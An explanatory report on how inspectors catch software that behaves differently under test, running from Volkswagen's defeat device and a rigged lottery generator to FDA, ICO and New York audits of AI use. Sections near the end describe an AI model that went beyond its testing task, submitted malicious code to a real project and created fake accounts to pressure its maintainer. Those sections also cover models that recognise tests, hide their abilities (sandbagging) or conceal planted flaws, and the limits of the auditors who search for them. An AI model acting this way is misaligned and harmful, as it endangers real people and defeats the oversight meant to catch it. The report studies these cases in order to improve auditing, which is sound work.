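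A company can make later changes to its files detectable without revealing their contents. It gives an outsider a "hash" of each file, a short code that a program calculates from the file's contents. Changing even one character of the file produces a different hash, but in practice nobody can recover the contents from the hash. During the inspection, the examiner calculates the hash of the file she is shown and compares it with the one the outsider holds.

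Logs held by others have limits too. A cloud company may know when its computers were running but not what they were used for, and a developer that owns its data centres may have no outside company keeping these records. A hash proves only that a file has not changed since the company deposited the hash. If staff put the wrong version number on a test report before depositing its hash, the hash will still match the mislabelled report.

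## Can an inspection catch software that behaves differently when tested?

An inspector who only repeats the official test will usually miss software that behaves differently at other times. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed US emissions tests for years because their software detected when a test was under way. A lottery's number generator passed its checks and then drew predictable numbers on a few evenings. Evidence from outside these checks exposed both frauds. Such behaviour is even harder to catch in AI models, because a model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

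### Volkswagen: a test with a published script

A manufacturer needs a certificate from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sell a car model in the United States. To get one, it must submit emissions results and describe every device that changes how the emission controls work. The tests take place on a dynamometer, which holds the car still while its wheels turn. The car follows a published pattern of speeds, and the main city test lasts 1,877 seconds and covers about 11 miles. Because the pattern is fixed, any laboratory can repeat the test, but the manufacturer also knows the exact pattern in advance.

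In the US Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, Volkswagen admitted that in 2006 its supervisors realised they could not build a diesel engine that met stricter US limits on nitrogen oxides and still appealed to buyers. Their staff instead wrote software with two modes, which regulators call a defeat device. The car met the limit during a test but sometimes emitted 35 times the amount the US standard allowed on the road.

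In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues later worked out from the code how the cars told a test from ordinary driving. The software assumed a test was under way until the evidence ruled it out, for example because the distance driven over time no longer matched any known test. This default was safer for Volkswagen because a car that mistook ordinary driving for a test ran cleaner than it needed to, while the opposite mistake could have exposed the fraud.

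Around 2012, parts began to fail in some Volkswagen customers' cars, and engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They explained this to two supervisors, who told them to destroy the document they had used. Volkswagen then made the software better at detecting a test by having it check whether anyone was turning the steering wheel. It installed the new version in cars it had already sold and told regulators that the update was an improvement.

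The fraud began to emerge when researchers at West Virginia University measured the exhaust of three vehicles on the road. Two were Volkswagens of the affected type, which emitted up to about 40 times the limit. Volkswagen staff learned of the results in March 2014.

The measurements showed a gap but not its cause. California's air regulator, CARB, ran more tests and asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions, but the company's staff blamed driving patterns and technical problems. Regulators then threatened not to certify the 2016 models. On 19 August 2015, a Volkswagen employee disobeyed his supervisors' instructions and told CARB that some cars treated their emissions differently on the dynamometer. The admission came about 17 months after the road results, and by then roughly 585,000 affected cars were in the United States. Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal fine.

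### The lottery generator that cheated on four evenings

Eddie Tipton was a security director at the Multi-State Lottery Association, which built random-number generators for state lotteries. He wrote the software for the generators it sold to Wisconsin, which used them for Megabucks, a game that draws six numbers from 49 every Wednesday and Saturday.

According to the Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2016), the association would have sent its code to an outside firm for verification before Wisconsin used the machines. Investigators later found that one file on the machines differed from the version the association had submitted. The substitute worked normally except after 8 p.m. on three days of the year, and only when those days fell on a Wednesday or Saturday. On those evenings it calculated the numbers from facts an insider could know, such as the machine's name.

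Four draws between 29 December 2007 and 29 December 2010 met the conditions. Megabucks held two draws a week, or 314 in that period, so the file altered just over 1% of them. Tipton's friend Robert Rhodes won a $2 million jackpot in the first of the four and told investigators that Tipton had given him the numbers on index cards.

So the certifier had examined a sound program, and the lottery was running a different one. There are two accounts of how that happened. Rhodes said Tipton told him that he made the swap while an outside auditor watched online, and that the substitute file had the same size and checksum (a simpler relative of the hash) as the real one. Fox News reported that someone installed the extra code after a security firm verified the generator. A modern hash, which is much harder to match on purpose, would expose a swap made after certification but not one made before it.

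Statistical tests would not have helped much either. The private testing company Gaming Laboratories International's *GLI Standards Composite Submission Requirements Version 1.2* (2016) requires certification of a generator that is new, moves to a new kind of hardware, or produces numbers outside the range already tested. A laboratory typically generates a very long run of numbers and checks whether each comes up about as often as it should and whether earlier numbers help predict later ones. Tipton's generators would have passed because their numbers were random on ordinary days, so even a million draws on a Tuesday morning would have included none of the altered ones.

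Even on the right evening, a single test draw would have produced six ordinary-looking numbers. Repeating the draw might have exposed the trick. Herb Delahanty, a consultant who examined the machines for the investigators, recreated the conditions of all four draws and reproduced each draw's winning numbers exactly.

He could do this because Wisconsin had kept the machines in locked storage after retiring them in 2013. Elsewhere, according to Fox News, the computers Tipton had worked on had been erased or destroyed. Iowa had opened the criminal investigation over a different prize, a $16.5 million jackpot that Rhodes tried to claim through third parties and the lottery did not pay. Prosecutors later won a conviction against Tipton over that jackpot.

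### A test covers only its own conditions

Volkswagen's software recognised when it was being tested, while Tipton's checked only the date and time and escaped detection because nobody happened to test it on the evenings when it behaved differently. Both test results were accurate for the conditions tested but gave very little evidence of how the software would behave under other conditions.

An older case falls between the two. Contag and colleagues recount that from 1991 to 1995, General Motors fitted Cadillacs with software that made the fuel mixture richer when the air conditioning was on. This fixed a stalling problem but pushed carbon monoxide above the limit. The official test missed the excess because testers ran the cars with the air conditioning off. General Motors paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

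Repeating the same test doesn't solve this, because every run of the city test covers the same half hour. Testers do better to vary the conditions and see whether the results change sharply. *Catching defeat devices*, a white paper from the ICCT, the research group that commissioned the West Virginia study, describes a seven-step method for doing this with cars without access to their code.

### Measuring, reading or asking

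| Remedy | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Measure in real use | Something measurable outside the test, and a clear limit | Shows a gap, not its cause |
| Read the code | The code actually installed, its documentation, and specialists | Reviewers may miss a trick they have not seen before |
| Question the engineers | People who know, and a reason for them to tell the truth | They may lie, or honestly not know |

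Road measurements worked well on Volkswagen because outsiders could get a car and measure its exhaust without the company's help. After the scandal, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. According to an article from the University of Michigan, about 90% exceeded the nitrogen oxide limit they had met in the laboratory, and emissions averaged more than six times the standard. Those manufacturers did not deny that their cars cut back on emission control, but argued that the law allowed it, for example to protect the engine. A large gap between laboratory and road emissions therefore doesn't settle whether a manufacturer cheated.

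In the lottery case, watching real draws would have revealed almost nothing, since four plausible sets of numbers among 314 do not stand out. Looking at who was winning would have been more useful. Tipton's brother had won a Colorado lottery in 2005, and the FBI had interviewed him about it.

Reading the code can establish why software behaves differently when tested, but the inspector has to recognise the relevant logic. Contag and colleagues used technical documents that car enthusiasts trade online. Bosch, which made the engine computer, had documented the test-detecting logic under the name "customer-specific acoustic condition", and one version of the diagram is on page 3,102 of an 8,771-page document. An inspector with a few days might well have assumed the logic related to engine noise.

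Once the researchers knew the pattern, they wrote a program that could check one version of the engine software in less than two minutes on average. It successfully analysed 924 versions and found a potential defeat device in 406. But the program looked only for Volkswagen's method. The same team studied a Fiat's code by hand and found a different device, based on a simple timer. They did not yet know whether a program could find it automatically. One of the researchers, Felix Domke, later took apart the software of dozens of engine computers. In a 2025 talk, Domke and Burger discussed how hard it is to document such findings well enough for a court.

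Gambling regulators have some experience requiring this kind of review. *Gaming Device Control Programs*, a set of standards from Ontario's regulator, AGCO, bans hidden code that can affect how a machine works and lets AGCO demand a new independent review after changes. Such a rule would have caught Tipton only if the reviewers had examined the file installed on the machines.

Volkswagen's engineers knew about the cheating from the start. In May 2006 one of them warned colleagues by email that the function was "pure" cheating on the test cycle and could not be used in the American project. Junior engineers objected that autumn. In November a supervisor decided to go ahead and told the meeting, in effect, not to get caught. An inspector who could read the department's email and speak privately to its junior staff might have uncovered the fraud before the first car reached a customer.

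Questioning from a distance was much less effective. On 24 March 2015, employees of Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, told CARB that their larger diesel engine did not have the problem found in the smaller one. CARB approved the cars the next day, although they also had a defeat device. Questioning finally worked when it was backed by road measurements that Volkswagen could not explain and a threat to its sales. But as the company prepared to confess, about 40 Volkswagen and Audi employees deleted thousands of documents, many of which Volkswagen later recovered.

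### What happens when an AI model thinks it is being tested?

A test scenario can contain clues that it is artificial, and the output of recent AI models often mentions them. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a safety report published with the model in November 2026 and quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, found increased signs that the model recognized when it was being evaluated.

A model might behave well only during a test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, shows that a model can also behave worse when it treats a situation as a test.

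In July 2026 AISI tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by giving it the task of retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted.

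Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August AISI was still unsure whether the model knew these people were real. AISI (2026) later investigated how the model's failure to stay within the limits it had been given contributed to the incident. Its researchers rebuilt the test as a simulation, replayed it, and questioned the model about what the test covered.

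Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation, but *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model's reasons for thinking so were invalid. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though Mythos 5 was the most prominent case.

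The model was right that the people in the replays were simulated, which limits what the replays prove about the original incident. But that doesn't explain why the model's answer to a direct question so often failed to match its actions. It also doesn't apply to the July incident, when the targets were real.

The danger for an examiner is that a developer will dismiss bad behaviour in a test because the model "knew" nothing was at stake. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence anyway. That seems right given the July incident, in which a model that supposedly took everything for a simulation was attacking a real project.

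Good behaviour is just as hard to interpret. In AISI's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. The lower attack rate fits both explanations, but the models should also behave better with customers if training explains it, and might not if awareness does.

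### A fault without an author

Volkswagen's own engineers and an engineering firm, IAV, developed the company's defeat device. IAV agreed to plead guilty to helping design and test the software and to pay $35 million, according to the US Department of Justice. Tipton, by his friend's account, wrote his file himself. In both cases, someone knew what the software did, and there was a specific piece of code to find.

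Developers train a language model's behaviour rather than writing it line by line. During training, a program adjusts billions of numbers so that the model's answers score better. Many of the scored tasks look like tests, so a model could pick up habits that appear mainly in test-like situations, even if no one at the company wanted or noticed this.

Developers can struggle to find the cause of such habits even in their own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examined four other cases, in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. Anthropic searched its training for the origin of the biased reasoning that Mythos 5 had shown in one of these cases, but could not identify a single root cause. It found that such reasoning was less common in its later models and suspected that changes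 in training were responsible.

This undermines two of the three remedies. An engineer can truthfully answer that she knows of no test-dependent behaviour, and there may be no line of code for a reviewer to find. Comparing the tested model with the released one cannot rule out such behaviour either, because the same file can behave one way in testing and another way after release. Examiners with white-box access can look for signs of test recognition inside the model, and researchers have run experiments on how much such access helps auditors.

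An examiner should still consider deliberate cheating, because a developer could train a model to do well on a known test. In that case there would be people responsible, emails and perhaps unhappy junior staff, as there were at Volkswagen. Even without that intent, the developer should have records of the tasks it trained the model on and how it scored them.

### Taking the model out on the road

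Of the methods for catching such software, measuring its behavior in real use works best for AI. An on-site inspection can also contribute most to this method, because the company holds the logs.

Suppose an examiner visits the maker of the pharmacy chatbot. In the company's official test, the chatbot left out a needed overdose warning in 2 of 1,000 conversations. She takes 1,000 real conversations from the logs in which a warning was also needed, and finds it missing in 60. (The numbers are invented.)

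That gap does not yet show that the chatbot recognises tests, because the official test contained only short conversations. When she sorts the real conversations by length, she finds 2 failures among 800 short ones and 58 among 200 long ones. She then reruns the 200 long conversations in the test set-up. If the warning is missing in about 58 again, the gap arose because the official test left out long conversations. If it is missing in only 2, something about the test set-up is changing the chatbot's behaviour. The chatbot may be recognising the test, but she should first check that the test used the same model version, instructions and filters that the pharmacists used.

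She would need complete logs that privacy rules allow her to read, and someone able to judge when a warning was needed. The comparison also can't show how the chatbot would behave in a situation that has not come up yet.

The volume of records is also a problem. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts from other tests that also had internet access. Staff found that set, which contained a fourth incident, in August 2026 while gathering records to share with METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed without finding any other case as serious.

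These transcripts came largely from tests and training, not from customers, and a Claude model reviewing other Claude models may share some of their blind spots. Still, the fourth incident turned up because someone was preparing records for an outsider, which any visit makes a company do.

An examiner can also ask for records that do not depend on what a model writes about itself, such as network traffic. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the institute's security team discovered the July incident on 28 July, when it noticed unusual data transfers leaving the institute's research systems.

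## What have inspections found about AI so far?

The few published inspections and audits that involve AI have mostly found fault with the people who make or use it. A drug maker had not checked documents that an AI system wrote for it, a heart-monitor company had not acted on complaints, and makers of recruitment software had tested their tools badly or not at all. Officials learned this from documents, complaint files and conversations. None of their published accounts describes anyone running the software to test it.

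### Purolea: an AI system wrote the procedures

FDA investigators inspected Purolea Cosmetics Lab, which made homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan, from 28 to 30 October 2025 and found insects, filth and leaves in several areas. The firm had released products without testing them for harmful microbes, and it trusted its suppliers' test certificates without checking that they were reliable. It also sold remedies for shingles and genital herpes that FDA had never approved. FDA reported these findings in *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter dated 2 April 2026.

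The owner told the investigators that she had used AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, to help the firm comply with FDA's rules. The agents had created its drug specifications, its procedures and its master production or control records, which set out how to make each product. FDA cited two violations related to this use of AI.

The first finding was that Purolea had not properly reviewed what the AI wrote. Under 21 CFR 211.22(c), a drug maker's quality unit has to approve or reject its procedures and specifications, whoever drafted them. The second was that the firm had sold drugs without first validating the process that made them. When the investigators pointed this out, the owner said she had not known about the requirement because the AI agent never told her.

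That reply is the closest thing in the letter to a finding about how well the AI worked, but it is weak evidence because its meaning depends on what she had asked the AI. An answer that left out process validation might have been reasonable if she had asked only for a production record for a cream, but it was a serious error if she had asked for everything the law required before she could sell the cream. Her chat history could have shown which she asked for, but FDA does not report that anyone looked at it or put the same question to the AI again.

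The FDA holds a firm responsible for its documents, so the investigators could establish both violations without knowing anything about the AI.

If the owner had not mentioned AI, most of the letter would have been the same, because the investigators could still have found the insects, the missing laboratory tests and the missing process validation. They might also have noticed that nobody had properly reviewed the procedures, by asking who had approved them or by comparing them with the work on the production floor. They probably would not have learned where the procedures came from, because a bad specification looks much the same whether an AI system, a consultant or the owner wrote it.

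This would have made little difference for Purolea, since the remedy is a competent review either way. It matters more for anyone trying to learn about AI from inspections. If the same AI agent gave the same incomplete advice to 50 small drug makers, 50 investigators could each record an isolated lapse, and FDA would see the pattern only if they all asked which tools the firm had used. For the same reason, we can't tell how many drug makers rely on AI by counting the warning letters that mention it.

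### How new was the Purolea letter?

FDA's warning letter to Purolea was the first to criticise a drug maker for how it used AI in its own quality work. FDA had sent earlier warning letters concerning AI, but they dealt with whether an AI product was itself a medical device that FDA should oversee, according to a law firm's note, Morgan Lewis' *FDA’s Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026). A trade article, *Use of AI Agents leads to the first FDA Warning Letter*, therefore overstates the case when it presents the Purolea letter as the first to concern AI.

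The letter does not mean FDA is against AI, according to an attorney cited in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026). FDA's instructions to Purolea support this view, since they allow the firm to use AI if it resumes production, provided that an authorised person in its quality unit reviews and clears every output.

This safeguard depends on the reviewer's knowledge. An owner who has never heard of process validation could read all of the AI's procedures without noticing that validation was missing.

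### iRhythm: two deaths in the complaint files

FDA investigators came closer to assessing an algorithm's performance at iRhythm Technologies, which makes the Zio AT heart monitor. The patient wears a patch that records the heart's electrical signal, and software picks out abnormal rhythms and sends them to a monitoring centre. FDA inspected the company's site in Cypress, California, from 25 July to 12 August 2022 and published its findings the following May in *iRhythm Technologies, Inc* (2023). The document refers to an algorithm rather than AI, but an investigator would ask much the same questions about either.

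The most serious finding was that the monitor stopped transmitting after 100 events that the patient had flagged, or 500 that the software had detected. Doctors would then see any later events only in the final report, after the patient had finished wearing the patch. Someone with very frequent events could therefore reach the limit and then have a dangerous arrhythmia while nobody was monitoring them.

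Patients were supposed to reach the limit only rarely, but investigators found many complaints in iRhythm's files, going back to at least 2019, which showed that patients reached it more often than that. The complaints included two deaths and significant arrhythmias that were not reported to physicians in time. FDA does not state that the limit caused the deaths. iRhythm argued that the limit was part of the design and not a fault. However, FDA had cleared the device for patients who were not critically ill, and the company was advertising it for "high-risk patients", for whom a gap in monitoring was most dangerous.

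A second fault prevented the clinical team from opening a patient's heart signal, which the system still collected, if nobody had completed the patient's registration. iRhythm had known about this since at least 2017, and the investigators confirmed 39 examples in its records of customer problems. On 1 September 2022, less than three weeks after the inspection, the company began a recall to warn doctors that monitoring could not start until registration was complete. As with the infusion pumps, users ran into the problem first, though one recall can't show how faults in AI devices usually come to light.

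The visit also uncovered deaths that should already have been reported to FDA. iRhythm learned of two patients' deaths, apparently the same two, on 25 October 2021. It had 30 days to report them, but FDA received the reports only in September and December 2022, so a search of FDA's database in summer 2022 would not have found them.

After the inspection, iRhythm reviewed 999,328 complaints and sent FDA 13 reports, or about one for every 77,000 complaints. An investigator who read 1,000 complaints at random would have had roughly a 1% chance of seeing one that led to a report. She would have had to search for something specific, such as deaths or the transmission limit. After the company's review, FDA named two more complaints that iRhythm should have reported.

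### Did anyone test the algorithm?

In September 2019, iRhythm adjusted an algorithm to improve its performance on certain events. The company concluded that the change would not significantly affect patients. The FDA disagreed, because the changed algorithm might miss arrhythmias or detect them wrongly. It wanted iRhythm to test the change on clinical data and apply for a new clearance.

FDA does not report testing either version. The inspection showed that iRhythm lacked the evidence FDA required, but not whether the change had made detection better or worse. To find that out, FDA would have needed both versions and heart recordings labelled by cardiologists. It could then have counted how many arrhythmias each version missed.

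iRhythm had estimated how likely the registration fault was to injure someone. FDA redid the calculation and found the estimate too low. The correct figure would have raised the risk from "low" to "medium" on the company's scale. FDA's staff could check the calculation from the documents alone, without access to the software.

### New York: one problem or seventeen?

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use software to help choose whom to hire or promote to have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, and to publish a summary of the results. The law covers tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), the audits measure only one type of bias, a difference in outcomes between groups, and only by race and gender.

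The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people from each group, then divides each group's rate by the highest one. If a tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.70. The ratio doesn't measure whether the people the tool selects can do the job.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential problems. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports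 that these concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether companies had posted the results properly. One company may account for several of the potential problems.

Both counts come from desk reviews, in which the city and the state read documents that employers had published but did not visit the employers or test their software. Reviewers can't tell from a published summary whether the employer gave its auditor all the data, or whether the auditor examined the version that now screens applicants.

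The sample would also have missed any employer that used such a tool but published no audit, which is a plainer violation. The 32 companies came from lists of published audits compiled at Cornell University and by the American Civil Liberties Union.

Both offices read the same documents, so access can't explain why one found one problem and the other found 17. The department didn't use its formal workbook for these reviews or consult the city's technology office, though it could have done both. Stricter judgement may also explain some of the gap, as it did among FDA's investigators.

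This resembles the second-team experiment suggested earlier, except that the second team knew the first team's results and was looking for its mistakes. If all 17 problems are real and include the city's single finding, the department caught about 6% of them. But nobody has confirmed the 17, and the department declined to investigate them fully, though it may look into some.

The Comptroller's staff also interviewed officials and called the city's 311 helpline, posing as people with complaints about hiring software. Three-quarters of these calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. This was a serious weakness, because the department mostly waited for complaints before it acted. It received very few and had not looked into why.

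In reply, the department said it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread violations. The lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because the department seldom looked for violations and most test callers could not reach it. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to consult the technology office, interview people and ask for demonstrations of the software. Demonstrations would bring the department closer to inspecting the software, although companies can choose what to show. The department refused to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about.

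### Britain: asking how the software was built

Between August 2023 and May 2024, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), audited companies that develop or provide AI recruitment tools. All the companies had agreed to take part. The auditors read policies, interviewed privacy and technical staff, and studied design documents and system specifications. The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) does not list hands-on testing among the audit methods. The audits did not cover generative AI, which produces text or images.

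One provider had launched its tool without a planned test of its accuracy, relying on the tool being "at least better than random". If half of all applicants are suitable, a tool that sorts 51% of them correctly meets that standard, because a coin toss would sort 50% correctly. The ICO was fairly lenient because the tool gave only indicative grades, which recruiters could correct. It said that being better than random would not usually be enough for a tool that made decisions by itself.

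An auditor can also discover that a test is unreliable without repeating it. Auditors found that several providers did not ask applicants for their ethnicity or gender. Instead, the providers used software to guess these, often from the applicant's name, and checked their tools for bias using the guesses.

Wrong guesses about applicants' race can hide real bias. Many providers used the "four-fifths rule", which requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's. A hypothetical tool that selects 50% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants has a ratio of 0.6, so it should fail. But suppose half the applicants whom the software labels as Black are in fact white, and everyone it labels as white is white. The apparent selection rate for Black applicants is then 40%, halfway between 30% and 50%, which raises the ratio to 0.8 and lets the tool pass.

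The ICO's auditors asked where the ethnicity data came from and found a weakness that was not visible in the published ratio, which on its own looked like a pass. The providers generally could not show that the guesses about people's ethnicity were accurate enough.

The auditors also compared what companies promised with what their systems did. One company stated in its privacy notice that it kept people's profiles for a year, but the year started again whenever it updated a profile, so it kept most of them indefinitely. The same company had tried to separate the data it used to train its AI from the data it used for testing, but it was unclear how it kept the two apart. Testing a model on examples it has already learned from makes the model look better than it is.

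The ICO made 296 recommendations. The companies accepted 97% of them in full and the rest in part, and those that gave feedback rated the audits at least 9 out of 10 on every question. The companies had volunteered, and a provider with something to hide could have declined, so the findings probably understate how bad the worst tools are.

### Which kinds of AI failure did they find?

| Kind of failure | What officials found |
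|---|---|
| Missing control | Purolea's unreviewed documents; iRhythm's algorithm change without the required evidence; a recruitment tool launched without a planned accuracy test |
| False or missing record | iRhythm's late reports of deaths; a privacy notice that misstated how long a company kept data |
| Fault visible in logs or complaints | iRhythm's transmission limit and unreadable patient data |
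| Rare or conditional behaviour | None that was still unknown to the company |

The table omits New York's 17 possible violations because the published accounts give too little detail to classify them. Some probably involve missing controls and others defective records.

The transmission limit was a conditional fault, since the monitor worked normally until it detected its 500th event. By the time FDA arrived, enough patients had reached the limit that the complaint file held many reports of the fault.

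A company's own review found a better example of a conditional fault that nobody had noticed. Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, describes a European drug company that used an AI tool to rate the severity of problems at its plants (*What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, Pharmaceutical Online). The quality team approved every rating, and each looked reasonable by itself. When reviewers compared several months of ratings, they saw that one site had never received a "high".

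The company had trained the model on data from a plant that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. When a problem did not contain words the model had been trained to detect, such as "sterile", the model rated it low or medium. Some of those problems should have been rated high.

An inspector could have caught this by sorting the ratings by site, without access to the model's internals. The quality team had been checking ratings one at a time and missed it, and an inspector doing the same would have missed it too, however careful she was. The review that FDA demanded from Purolea, in which a person clears each output, has the same weakness.

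### What Europe's draft rules would let inspectors ask for

*Annex 22*, a draft annex on AI that regulators published alongside the revised Annex 11, would give inspectors more to work with. PIC/S, a network of inspectorates, helped write the draft, which covers AI models in "critical" uses, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

The draft covers only models that stay fixed while in use and always give the same output for the same input. A camera system that sorts tablets could qualify. The draft excludes models that keep learning during use. It also excludes large language models, the kind behind chatbots, because they can answer the same question differently each time. Firms should not use either type for critical work. In less critical work, a qualified person must make sure that the output is suitable.

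If the tablet plant from earlier used a camera and an AI model to reject cracked tablets, an inspector could use the draft to ask for a description of the model's intended job, including the rare kinds of crack. She could also ask for the pass mark, which the firm must set before the test, and for evidence that it is at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces. If human sorters catch 96% of cracked tablets, the model must catch at least 96%. The firm would therefore need to have measured its sorters' catch rate, which it may never have done.

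The inspector could also ask who had seen the test pictures. The draft requires a firm that sets aside some of its pictures for testing to keep them from the people who train the model. The firm must also log who opens or changes them, and record when and how many times it uses them.

The number of uses matters because a firm can get a good score by trying repeatedly. Suppose the plant's engineers build 20 versions of the model, each of which catches 95% of cracked tablets on average. They test every version on pictures of the same 100 cracked tablets and report the best score. If the versions make their mistakes independently, there is a slightly better than even chance that at least one of them catches 99 or more. The usage record would list all 20 attempts, including the 19 left out of the test report. Ava's analysts did something similar when they ran trial injections and reported the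 one that passed.

After the test, the draft would also require a firm to assess whether any change to the model or the process around it calls for a new test, and to justify a decision not to run one. The firm would have to keep checking that the data going into the model still resemble the data it was designed for. That check could have revealed the trouble with the packaging site much sooner.

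All of this evidence comes from the firm, and the draft has no instruction for inspectors to test a model themselves. But such tests would be easy, because the draft covers only fixed models with repeatable outputs. An inspector could pick 50 of the stored test pictures and have the firm run them again while she watched. The results should match the original report exactly. If they don't, the model, the pictures or the report must have changed, and the inspector can ask the firm to explain why. This check would be less useful for a chatbot, which can give a different answer the second time even if nothing has changed.

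The European Medicines Agency (EMA) is reconsidering the ban on generative AI in critical work, and many commenters on the draft wanted to use the technology in manufacturing, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*. The agency held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to hear from experts about possible safeguards. The outcome could also matter outside Europe, since two FDA staff serve on the drafting group, according to ISPE, a society of pharmaceutical engineers.

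The timetable for Annex 22 has slipped. EMA (2026) reported that the draft had received about 1,300 comments by February 2026, and Bhandari writes that the agency then expected to finish by the end of the year. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting that June, give early 2027 as the publication date. Annex 22 was still a draft in early November, so inspectors could not yet hold a drug maker to it.

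## What would an examiner of an AI developer need to see?

An examiner would need the developer's training records, earlier versions of its models, logs of how its own staff use them, and time with the people who handle its alerts. The finished model is not enough, because auditors in experiments have often failed to find faults that researchers deliberately planted in a model. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company in July 2026, most of them ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release. European law lets officials demand some of this evidence, while the main American state laws rely on what companies report.

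### Can auditors find a fault that someone planted?

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an "auditing game", described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a model to have a hidden flaw, then asked four teams to find it without telling them what it was. The model's training included documents about reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. According to the documents, these programs give higher scores to answers with certain odd features, such as chocolate in recipes. The flaw was that the model had learned to include these features, even adding chocolate to dishes that did not call for it.

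Three of the teams could examine the model's internals and search its training data, and all three found the flaw within the three days allowed. The fourth team could only question the model and did not find the flaw. This suggests that access matters, but one failed team is weak evidence. The game also doesn't show how much each kind of access helped, because the successful teams had both.

Later experiments covered many more models by using AI agents as auditors. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An auditing agent investigated each model, made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right.

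| What the agent could use | Share of runs in which it found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus records of conversations from an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that wrote many varied prompts (best version) | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a tool that pushed the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The last tool, which needs white-box access, made the agent worse at its job. Other white-box tools helped with some models, but none matched the best black-box ones. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often had useful evidence but ignored it or could not tell it from noise. A drug inspector who opens an audit trail she can't interpret has the same problem. The agent ran on a small, cheap model, so a skilled person might get more out of the same tools.

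Success also depended on the behaviour. With ordinary chat, the agent identified a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17. With the recorded conversations, it identified the animal welfare behaviour in 37 runs and the deference in 41. An examiner who relies on a single method may therefore detect one fault reliably but often miss another.

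The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder game, in which auditors could also make false accusations. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes five models, two of which had been trained to hide their abilities during tests. The other three were harmless but had odd habits that might look suspicious. A small team spent 160 person-hours on the models and judged one of the five correctly. It missed one of the two that were hiding their abilities and wrongly accused all three harmless ones.

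The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It judged two of the five correctly, slightly fewer than the 2.5 expected from random guessing. But after training on a single correct answer to a test question, the models that had been hiding an ability showed it in full. Harmless models sometimes improved too, so improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. This uncertainty matters less to an examiner who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be, but she would need permission to retrain a copy.

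### How far do planted faults stand in for real ones?

FDA has never measured how many faults its investigators miss. Unlike real inspections, these auditing games have a known right answer, so every miss can be counted. But their detection rates don't carry over to a visit to an AI company.

One reason is that the rates depend on how researchers plant the fault. In AuditBench, the best tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs on one group of models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. Models that had learned from example conversations were harder to audit, and when those models also had the stronger training against confession, the tool gave little advantage over ordinary chat. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a similar problem with medical models that had a planted bias. The more often a model put its bias into words, the more often an auditor with black-box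 access found it (correlation 0.79). White-box tools helped auditors find racial bias, but one of them made age bias harder to find.

Planted faults may be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues point out that the people who made their models were trying to beat the auditors, while a model that picked up a bad habit by accident might reveal it in its written reasoning. Planted faults may also be easier to find, since one round of extra training might not remove a habit that a model had developed for reasons of its own.

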